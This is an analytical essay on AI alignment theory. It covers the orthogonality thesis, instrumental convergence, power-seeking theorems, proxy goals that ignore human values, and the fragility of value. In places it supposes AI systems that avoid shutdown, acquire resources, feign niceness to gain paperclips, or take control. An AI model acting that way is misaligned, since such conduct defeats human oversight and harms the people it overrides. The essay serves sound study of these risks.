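Bostrom makes the same point about final goals in general. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it usually has a reason to protect them from change. One of the exceptions he lists is important here, because it concerns agents that have goals about their own goals. Many people want their lives to be about something worthwhile, so if they discover that their great ambition is pointless, they have a reason to look for a better one. A paperclip maximiser, by definition, has no such desire. If we expect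 it to be embarrassed by its goal, we may be mistakenly attributing this human desire to it.

Another of Bostrom's exceptions is that an agent might discard part of its utility function if storing it takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. This would be a greater threat to a long, complicated set of values than to a goal like making paperclips.

Sharon Street defends Parfit's man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imagined people whose values are bizarre but involve no inconsistency or factual error. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible. Another spends his life counting blades of grass. Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so these eccentrics are not missing any truth about what matters. She suspects that the Tuesday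 case seems irrational largely because we haven't imagined the man in enough detail.

The agent in her detailed version is called Indy. Richard Yetter Chappell describes the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Indy's psychology changes on a regular cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and it doesn't bother him, so his indifference seems quite sensible. But Chappell objects that this is no longer Parfit's case, because Indy's Tuesdays feel different from his other days. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain.

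Chappell therefore proposes a test. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering will feel as bad as it would on any other day, even if that requires tricking him into thinking it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

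Chappell seems right about the Tuesday case, but it gives little support to the third premise, because we can call the man irrational without expecting him to change. He also differs from a pure paperclip maximiser, because he cares about pain on every other day of the week, and you can appeal to that concern to criticise his exception for Tuesdays. A machine that valued all paperclips except those made on Tuesdays would be open to a similar complaint. A machine that wants only paperclips is more like Street's grass counter, because it has no wider concern for you to appeal to.

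### The moral realist case

Moral realists think some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants. Some of them use this to argue against the orthogonality thesis. They expect a sufficiently general reasoner to discover what is worth pursuing, just as it would discover mathematical truths, and they expect a rational agent to pursue what it knows is worth pursuing. On this view, a superintelligence would give up paperclips for something like happiness.

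There are some good arguments that an intelligent agent would give up a pointless goal. A machine able to take over the world would need calculus and logic, which are not about anything you can see or touch, so it would be odd if its reasoning failed only in ethics. Humans evolved to survive and reproduce, yet by reflecting they have learned to distrust some of their instincts, such as disgust at harmless things. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser also doesn't show that we should expect one. We can imagine a brilliant scientist who denies evolution, but we would still expect a brilliant scientist to accept it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it strange that a machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

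Bostrom's main answer is that an agent can pursue any course of action if it has a strong enough standing desire to. Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without the help of a desire, and if he was right, learning what is good won't by itself motivate the machine. But Bostrom's answer doesn't depend on Hume's view. If believing that happiness is good produces some motivation, a machine with a much stronger desire for paperclips will still make paperclips, just as someone who sincerely believes he should give away half his salary may buy a boat instead. Bostrom adds that even if certain beliefs motivate on their own, a machine might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring them.

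Realists can reply that modern AI systems get their goals through training, not directly from engineers, so nobody can assume that a system will have an overriding desire for paperclips. This is a fair point about what to expect, but nobody can assume that such a desire will be absent either, and Bostrom's claim is only about what is possible.

A more ambitious reply is that no agent could fully understand what is good and keep a standing desire that conflicts with it. Realists sometimes argue for this by saying that a fully rational agent would respond to the reasons there are. If that is what "fully rational" means, the claim is true by definition, but then we need grounds for thinking that a very capable machine must be fully rational. As Parfit's man illustrates, someone can reason flawlessly about how to get what he wants and still want something absurd.

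The comparison with mathematics doesn't show that an intelligent agent would give up a pointless goal. If a paperclip maximiser gets its calculus wrong, its rockets miss and its factories fail, so it has good reason to correct the error. But a false view about what is worth pursuing might be consistent with its other views and not reduce the number of paperclips it makes. A moral realist may answer that intelligence also lets an agent grasp moral truths directly, as well as making its existing views more consistent. The realist may be right, but the whole case then depends on a claim about intelligence that most defenders of the orthogonality thesis would reject.

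Bostrom concedes that some combinations of intelligence and goals are unlikely or unstable. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that exceptions like these exclude so many combinations that they defeat the thesis, and notes that Bostrom called them "weak constraints" in 2012 but dropped the word "weak" in his 2014 book. But the goal of making paperclips isn't one of these exceptions, because it is easy to hold and intelligence helps to achieve it.

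### Learning where a goal came from

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace finds it contradictory to imagine a machine reflective enough to defeat all its rivals but "oblivious enough to never notice its terminal target is a training artifact."

The machine could know exactly which quirk of its training made it want paperclips and still want them. People often keep desires after learning where they came from. Most educated parents know that parental love evolved because it helped genes spread, and they don't love their children any less for knowing it. People also know that the sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, yet they invented contraception so they could satisfy the desire without reproducing.

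The objection would also apply to other goals. If designers trained a machine to be kind, its kindness would also be a product of training. If competition gave a machine the goal of becoming ever more intelligent, as lumpenspace expects, the causes of that goal wouldn't justify it either. Learning that a goal came from training or selection therefore can't by itself be a reason to drop paperclips but keep kindness or the pursuit of intelligence.

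But philosophers have argued that people should be more troubled by the origins of their values than they are. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and there is no reason to think that this tracked what is really good.

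These arguments weaken the comparison with humans, because people don't keep every value whose origin they discover. Someone who sees the desire for revenge as a leftover from ancestral conflicts may well stop trusting it. Philosophers have used narrower versions of these arguments against particular values, including retribution, egoism and the preference for our own species.

A debunking argument, however, removes the justification for a belief. After learning about the pill, you would no longer be justified in claiming that baobabs are Australian, but you could still go ahead with a plan to plant one because you like how they look. Street is also a leading proponent of evolutionary debunking, and she uses it against the idea that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. She concludes that morality depends on our attitudes, and on that view the fact that our attitudes have a history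 does not undermine morality.

A paperclip maximiser that makes no claim about what is good has no moral belief for the argument to undermine. If the guise of the good is true and the machine does believe that paperclips are good, the argument could undermine that belief, but it isn't clear what would happen next. A person who gives up on retribution can fall back on other values, such as wanting fewer crimes, but the paperclip maximiser has no other values. Dale and Saad describe an ambitious debunking argument according to which our values are mistaken beyond repair, and any judgement about which values should replace them is open to the same doubt. Critics of the paperclip story expect the machine to improve, but if it were persuaded by this argument, it might instead stop acting altogether or keep making paperclips because it had nothing better to do.

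A machine with something like human morality would probably hold its values as beliefs about what is right, and it might want those beliefs to be justified. Dale and Saad warn that an AI could change its values in response to a debunking argument whether or not the argument is sound. If so, reflection may be more likely to make a machine stop caring about people than to make it stop wanting paperclips.

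## How many different outcomes a capable agent could produce

A machine that keeps a pointless goal will reshape the world to suit it. Whether it matters which pointless goal it keeps depends partly on how different the resulting worlds would be. The commenter who gave the diamond example thought they could be very different. We can answer part of this question by counting the possible outcomes, leaving aside whether any of them is worth having.

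### Possible, reachable and best outcomes

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) that the matter and energy of the observable universe can hold about 10^90 bits of information. Each bit doubles the number of distinguishable states, so 10^90 bits allow about 2^(10^90) states. That number has about 3 × 10^89 digits, far more than the observable universe has atoms.

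An agent could bring about only a tiny share of these states. It starts with particular matter in a particular place, can't outrun light and can't create energy. It also has to find a plan, and a state can be physically possible even though nobody could work out how to reach it, as with the goal about a cryptographic hash of the universe that Yudkowsky excludes from the orthogonality thesis. The agent's goal then determines which of the reachable outcomes is best.

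A toy universe with 100 cells, each containing one of ten materials, has 10^100 possible arrangements. Any of them could be the best outcome for some goal, because you can always write a goal that scores that arrangement 1 and all others 0. But most of these goals are about as long as a full list of what each cell contains. Only about 2.5 × 10^30 goals can be written in 100 bits or fewer, so goals this short can single out at most that many arrangements, which is a large number but a tiny fraction of 10^100.

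The goal "as much of material 1 as possible" has a single best arrangement, with material 1 in every cell. The best arrangement for the same goal with material 2 has material 2 in every cell, so the two don't match anywhere. Two arrangements picked at random would match in about ten cells. So two goals that lumpenspace would presumably call equally thin lead to universes that differ more than random ones typically do. Lumpenspace could answer that these universes are identical except for the name of the material, and they do have the same pattern. But other short goals produce other patterns, such as stripes, or a sequence of materials that follows the digits of pi.

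Limits on what an agent can change may also make different goals harder to tell apart. Suppose the universe starts with ten cells of each material, and the agent can move materials but can't convert one into another. It can then reach 100!/(10!)^10 arrangements, or about 2 × 10^92. All of them contain ten cells of material 1 and ten of material 2, so an agent that wants as much as possible of either has no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. A real diamond maximiser would have more freedom, since it could collect carbon from many places and make more by fusing helium, as stars do.

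### Goals that can be satisfied

Now suppose the agent can convert materials again, and wants exactly 50 cells of material 1. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50 cells, and about 5 × 10^47 ways to fill the other cells with the remaining nine materials. So about 5 × 10^76 arrangements satisfy the goal perfectly, and the agent has no preference among them.

Something other than the goal must then determine which of these arrangements the agent produces, such as a weaker preference, the effort each plan takes or the universe's starting state. If the universe begins with 49 cells of material 1 and the agent slightly dislikes effort, it will convert one cell and leave the other 99 alone. Goals of this kind are also easier to combine. Two agents that each want as much as possible of a different material can't both succeed, but ten agents that each want exactly ten cells of a different material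 can all succeed in the same universe, with any of the 2 × 10^92 arrangements above.

But an agent with such a goal won't necessarily stop. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, and which can never be certain that it has made them. If success scores 1 and failure 0, raising its confidence from 99.99% to 99.999% adds 0.00009 to the expected score. The goal gives the machine no reason to pass up that gain, even if it has to turn a planet into equipment for counting paperclips. For the agent to leave most of the world alone, it must also give weight to the downsides of its actions, or accept some level of confidence below certainty.

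### Different goals, same early moves

Agents that want very different things may behave alike for a long time. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its goals, becomes smarter, develops technology and acquires resources.

Ten agents are each alone in their own copy of the toy universe, and each wants as much as possible of a different material. Each starts in control of one cell. In one turn, an agent can either double the number of cells it controls or fill all its cells with a material of its choice. Seven doublings are enough to control all 100 cells, so an agent with eight turns should double seven times and then fill everything. The ten agents make the same first seven moves, so an observer couldn't tell them apart until the eighth, when they produce ten universes, no two of which match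 in any cell.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions a similar idea from economics called turnpike theory, in which certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. The name compares such a path to a motorway that drivers use for most of a long journey, wherever they are going.

These early moves could include good behaviour. Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser might pretend to be nice for a while because it expects this to lead to more paperclips. It would do science for the same reason.

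Not every goal needs this kind of preparation. An agent that wanted just one cell of material 1 would fill its only cell on the first turn and never expand. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) questions whether most goals favour the means on Bostrom's list. One of Gallow's examples is a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

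### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tried to make instrumental convergence precise. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states, in which the agent's action in each state determines the next state or the odds of reaching it. Each state carries a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

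POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, with each step's reward worth γ times as much as the one before. E averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of ½. If the agent can choose either to stay in a state forever or to move permanently to one neighbouring state, the first state has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

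The theorems work by rearranging the rewards. Take three states in which an agent could stay for ever, one of which is being shut down, and give them rewards of 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to do this, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will avoid being shut down. With a thousand such states and a thousand different rewards, shutdown comes out best in one arrangement out of a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of final outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller, whatever rewards you start with. (The theorem also requires that neither set shares any states with the remaining options.)

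So the theorems are about the number of different outcomes. Staying switched on serves most goals because an agent can't reach most of the outcomes it might want once it has been switched off. If all goals led to much the same outcome, this argument for instrumental convergence would fail.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they stress that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also describe a small environment in which, for most reward functions, the optimal action is not the one that leads to more POWER. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect from one outcome to another.

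Counting goals in this way is awkward because the result depends on the number of states, even when an agent would hardly distinguish between them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that any sensible agent would value these states similarly, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. The toy universe has the same weakness. If material 1 came in a thousand shades, there would be far more arrangements, but an agent that didn't care about shades would behave exactly as before.

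Thorstad also objects that we learn little about a trained agent by counting rearranged rewards. A person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her didn't come close to having the opposite preference, however many reversed versions of her values we can list. This is a good objection to reading the counts as probabilities. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

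Gallow's criticism is different, because it grants that we know nothing about the machine's desires and should treat them as random. Each possible world gets an independent random score, and no world is favoured in advance. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts and scores drawn from a bell curve, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose consequences are predictable. An act that could lead to many worlds gets an average of many scores, which is less likely to be the highest. In one illustration, three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. This doesn't favour the means on Bostrom's list, since making yourself smarter may well make your future less predictable.

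When one choice leads to others, Gallow does find a bias toward keeping one's desires and toward acts that leave more choices for later. (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) An act that leaves more choices open begins more plans, so it is more likely to begin the best one. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be best, and Gallow doesn't know which effect is larger in general. The agents in Gallow's model can also care about what they do along the way, unlike those of Turner and colleagues, who care only about the states they visit, so a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to take over the planet.

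Gallow shows that complete ignorance of an agent's goals is weak evidence that it will seize resources. But this result relies on the random utility function, which gives every world a separate random score, and few people in this dispute have such a goal in mind. A paperclip maximiser gives similar scores to similar worlds, and more metal and energy nearly always help it reach higher-scoring ones. Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finding "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, without claiming that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

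### What happens to everything a goal leaves out

More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A machine's goal might include neither. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what would happen to the things a goal leaves out.

In one model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U increases with every one of them. A robot pursues a proxy goal that increases with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. Resources are limited, so every feasible state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute because more of any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

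Their first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be as low as it can go. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. Then the robot, even if it didn't dislike that attribute, could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal. That would raise its score, so the state wouldn't be final.

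As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, such a final state needn't be bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For every utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This tends to be true when each attribute matters less, or is harder to increase, the more of it you have. If some ignored attribute can also fall far enough, then pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below u, however low you set u. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

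They give the example of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If we also assume that none can fall below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A recommender that pursues only revenue and engagement quality brings each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. One that pursues only revenue reaches a total of 10. The floor at zero limits the loss, whereas the second theorem requires floors low enough for utility to fall as far as you like.

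The toy universe behaves the same way. Each cell can contain only one material, so an agent that wants as much as possible of material 1 will get rid of the other nine. But the theorems don't cover an agent that wants exactly 50 cells of material 1, because they assume the robot always prefers more of whatever its goal mentions. They also assume ignored attributes only use up resources, but real things can be useful. A machine that cared only about paperclips would keep its engineers healthy until it had something better to replace them, so their usefulness may delay the result more than prevent it.

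Goals are likely to leave things out because complete ones are so hard to write. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the problem to contracts between people, which routinely fail to cover every situation because covering them all would be impossible or too expensive. People often expect to renegotiate a contract when they know more.

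Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that renegotiation can also work in their model. If the robot wastes nothing, people can keep giving it a new goal that mentions whatever they currently care about most. They will keep gaining as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than they can react or prevent them from changing its goal. They could also gain if the robot held every ignored attribute constant, but that is hard when nobody can list the attributes.

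Some later work describes agents for which the loss is limited. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI agent that values both its firm's expected profit and its score on an unauthorised task. The agent diverts capacity to the task until the gain in score from one more unit only offsets the lost profit. Because the score is logarithmic, each further unit adds less to it, and the agent can stop well short of diverting everything. This is consistent with the theorems, because profit is part of the agent's goal. It suggests that an agent with a misplaced interest may still preserve something its owners want if it gives that thing enough weight.

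Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would pursue their instructions so literally. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that language models recognise what people leave unsaid, but what a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it would act with that much power. The theorems concern the goal the agent actually pursues, which may include more or less than its instructions.

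### Whether efficiency makes all optimised universes alike

Someone could accept all these counts and still expect every highly optimised universe to look much the same. There may be one best way to collect starlight, store energy and build computers, and every sufficiently advanced agent might find it. Flight evolved separately in different lineages of animals, and computer vision systems reliably learn to detect edges, as Turner and colleagues mention. Agents with different goals could similarly arrive at the same designs because they face the same physical laws.

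Agents with different goals might plausibly build similar tools, but two factories with identical machinery can make different products. An agent maximising the number of some physical object would also eventually have a reason to turn most of its machinery into more of that object. A diamond maximiser's universe would then consist mainly of carbon, and a paperclip maximiser's mainly of steel or whatever else makes the most clips. The two universes would have looked most alike earlier, while the agents were still building.

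Agents that want to compute something would have less reason to dismantle their machines, so their universes might look identical from a distance. One universe's computers could be calculating digits of pi while another's simulated billions of people, and the universes would differ in the states of those computers. Even if efficiency determined all but one in a billion of Lloyd's 10^90 bits, the remaining 10^81 bits would allow 2^(10^81) different states. Efficiency would make the outcomes alike only if it determined what the machines compute as well as how they are built, but a fast computer can run almost any program.

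The objection would be stronger if agents never finished preparing. In the toy universe, they diverge on the eighth turn because nothing is left to conquer. If rivals or natural hazards forced every agent to keep expanding and improving itself forever, each might have to use nearly all its resources to gather more. Their goals would then have much less influence on what the universe contained, although even agents that only made themselves more intelligent could do so in many different ways.

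## How much value is lost when an agent's values differ from ours

How much value is lost when an agent has the wrong goal depends on whose standard of value we use, so we can't measure the loss by counting the universes the agent could produce. Here we use the standard of a person with ordinary human values, and leave aside whether anything is good by a standard that doesn't depend on humans. How fast does value fall by this standard as a machine's values move away from the person's?

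Yudkowsky thinks value falls very fast as an agent's values move away from ours. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He then considers other omissions. A mind that enjoys the feelings we enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, could go around feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that places no value on experience could make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be ruinous on its own, but not that every omission would be.

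A mind that doesn't get bored still has a reason to try new things, because otherwise it will miss better options. But this reason only justifies a limited amount of exploration. If the mind has time for a billion experiences and a thousand kinds to choose from, it can try each kind once, then spend the remaining 999,999,000 on the best one. Humans want new things even after finding something excellent, and Yudkowsky regards this as a product of our particular evolution that most other minds wouldn't share.

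He says he'd be happy with a galaxy of strange beings unlike us, whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But people who say they would welcome any future are probably imagining beings who are conscious, enjoy their lives and do more than one thing. These are preferences too, and a paperclip maximiser has no reason to satisfy them.

### Why small differences might matter

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole value, so they don't show that smaller errors would be as bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, looks for a more general argument. He compares agents by what they would value on reflection, after resolving the contradictions in their motives. The claim he examines is that if two agents' values on reflection differ even slightly, a future that one of them optimises extremely hard will be worth little to the other.

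This can apply in both directions. A machine with slightly inhuman values would place little value on the best future humans could create, which gives it a reason to take control even if humans would treat it well. But we can't infer from the claim how much people's values would differ after reflection, since two people who disagree today might end up with the same values.

The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is called extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, and the extremal version concerns extreme values of the measure. Suppose a machine maximises U, a slightly wrong copy of the evaluator's true utility function V. Among familiar outcomes, those that score well on U also score well on V. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of outcomes, where this correlation may break down.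 If it does, the highest possible U is no evidence about V, so you should expect no more V than in a random arrangement of matter, in which most people would see little worth.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. For example, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. But Alexander suggests that at the extremes, utilitarians should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers should spend all their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

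As Carlsmith says, the argument isn't airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. For example, if U and V jointly follow a bell curve across all possible outcomes, with a correlation of 0.9, then an outcome five standard deviations above average on U will be, on average, 4.5 standard deviations above average on V. Searching harder would raise both scores, and a machine with the slightly wrong goal would lose only about a tenth of the possible gain. Extreme optimisation is therefore ruinous only if the correlation breaks down at the extremes, as it does between smiles and happiness once a machine can manufacture smiles without people.

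The argument for value fragility also relies on several premises about the machine:

- It optimises strongly, searching far beyond familiar outcomes and producing the best one it finds.
- Its goal can't be satisfied, so it always has a use for more matter and energy.
- Nobody can bargain with it, because nobody else has anything it needs or the power to resist it.
- Its goal shares no component with the evaluator's values that would still carry weight at the extremes.

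If one of these is false, much of what the evaluator cares about may survive. The loss also depends on what the evaluator values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be about as content with a universe of paperclips as with an empty one.

### Averages and products

The value of a partial success also depends on how different goods combine. Suppose a perfect future has ten features, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and a machine achieves each at 80% of its ideal level. If the future's value is the average of the ten levels, it is worth 80% as much as the perfect future. If its value is their product, it is worth about 11% as much (0.8^10).

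The following table adds some other cases. The last column multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives their geometric mean.

| How well the future does on ten features | Average | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 80% | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine perfect, one at 50% | 95% | 50% | 93% |
| Nine perfect, one at 1% | 90% | 1% | 63% |
| Nine perfect, one missing | 90% | 0% | 0% |

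An average suits goods that can make up for each other. If you care about ten separate villages, a disaster in one doesn't make life in the other nine any worse. When the value of each good depends on the others, a product fits better. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, behaves like a product because halving the number of people, the length of their lives and their well-being per year leaves only an eighth of the total.

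The geometric mean separates two kinds of fragility, because it falls to zero if one feature is missing, as the product does, but stays fairly high when ten features each fall modestly short. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is missing a feature, so it supports the zeros in the bottom row of the table but gives no particular support to the 11% in the top row. To get the 11%, you need to know that the features multiply and what it means to achieve 80% of, say, friendship.

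Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of the future may well behave like a product of several factors. They think a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of many kinds of happy, engineered drones. In their toy model, each factor takes an independent random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

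This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one of them right may be more likely to get the others right. At the opposite extreme, if all five factors always had the same value, about 13% of futures would reach half the score of one at the 99.9th percentile, which is still a minority but a much larger one than if the factors were independent.

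### Demanding standards of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few futures are close to the best according to that view, and "easygoing" if many are. They set the value of human extinction at 0 and of the best feasible future at 1, and call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5. The scores represent preferences between gambles, so if you give a future a score of 0.4, you would rather toss a coin between the best future and extinction than have that future for certain.

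A future that many people would expect to be satisfied with might still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion very happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, nature thrives and nobody goes to war. These people might own conscious digital beings as property. They might fill space with blissful machines even though knowledge and friendship also matter, or devote enormous resources to knowledge and friendship even though only bliss matters. They might also stay in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with people glad to be alive.

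The last of these possibilities matters most on a linear view, which holds that doubling the resources always doubles the value people can create. The part of the universe that humans could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, the best experiences are far better than good ones. They mention a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, and an intense experience isn't necessarily a valuable one.

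Views that put a ceiling on value may not be more forgiving of differences in values. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any distant aliens, humanity's contribution may be such a small part of the total that its value is still almost proportional to the resources used. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this problem, but then it matters whether you add up good and bad things separately.

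Suppose x units of good are worth 1 − (½)^x, and x units of bad subtract the same amount. A future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5. A future with five units of good and none of bad is worth about 0.97, so the second future is much better. If you instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first future has nine net units and is worth 0.998, which makes it slightly better than the second.

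Separate counting is very fussy about bad things. If a utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, then one star system's worth of equally bad things will cancel about half the value of a civilisation that spans the universe. Combined counting is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad ones is no better than extinction, yet adding a utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such problems leave few plausible easygoing views.

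Their conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can make them sound barren when they aren't. The common-sense utopia scores very low on a linear view, but it contains a hundred billion happy people, while a universe of paperclips contains none. A machine that produced this utopia by mistake would have done something wonderful, even though it would have lost nearly all possible value on the linear view.

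Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how likely a mostly great future is if people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Even if few possible futures are mostly great, people could still reach one if they come to agree on which futures those are, or if groups with different values trade so that each gets most of what it wants.

### Learned values and time to correct them

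Examples meant to show that value is fragile usually involve somebody writing down what people care about and forgetting an item. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, the researcher Katja Grace doubts that such examples are a good guide to the errors a modern system would make. She argues that a person listing the parts of a face may forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has studied many faces will usually produce something very face-like, even if it isn't perfect. A system that learned about human flourishing from examples might likewise make mistakes much less drastic than leaving out consciousness.

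Grace questions the premise that the machine's goal shares no important component with ours. A commenter replied that a maximiser would look for errors in its model of human morality and exploit them. A system that produces convincing faces when asked for a typical one can produce something that looks nothing like a face when it searches for the image its own face detector scores highest. So the comparison with faces is more reassuring if the machine imitates good outcomes than if it searches for the highest-scoring one.

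Grace also argues that a wrong goal is most dangerous if the machine takes over suddenly and keeps that goal forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than their influence grows. She notes that the world is already full of agents whose aims conflict with broad human values, including corporations and some individuals, and that laws and social pressure restrain them. Even if correction eventually stopped, she thinks the values in place by then might be good enough to produce a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable.

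This challenges the premises that the machine optimises strongly and that nobody can bargain with it. It doesn't refute the claim that a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous if an all-powerful maximiser pursued it. Grace accepts that imperfect alignment would be a big problem after a sudden takeover, though she doubts that it would destroy all value. How fast correction needs to be is an empirical question, and she hadn't seen much analysis of it.

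### Goals that are partly right

*On the fragility of values* argues that a partly right goal can be good enough. Suppose a machine maximises V + W, where V is again everything the evaluator cares about and W is something unrelated. If V can reach 100 and W can only range from 0 to 1, the machine will never choose an outcome with V below 99, because it could get a total of at least 100 by maximising V alone. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once somebody has fully defined them, but that the process of defining them is fragile.

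The result is different if W can grow without limit. If each galaxy can yield either one unit of V or two units of W, the machine will use every galaxy for W, and the shared component V won't help us. But if V levels off, so that one planet provides 90 of its 100 units, the machine may well use one planet for V and everything else for W. A shared component therefore protects us best when either our values or the machine's other goals are easy to satisfy.

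A commenter on the essay added that things can exist in large quantities without anybody trying to maximise them, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. A machine could likewise produce something we value as a by-product of its other activities. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems about ignored attributes suggest that a strong optimiser would look for ways to eliminate by-products that used up resources.

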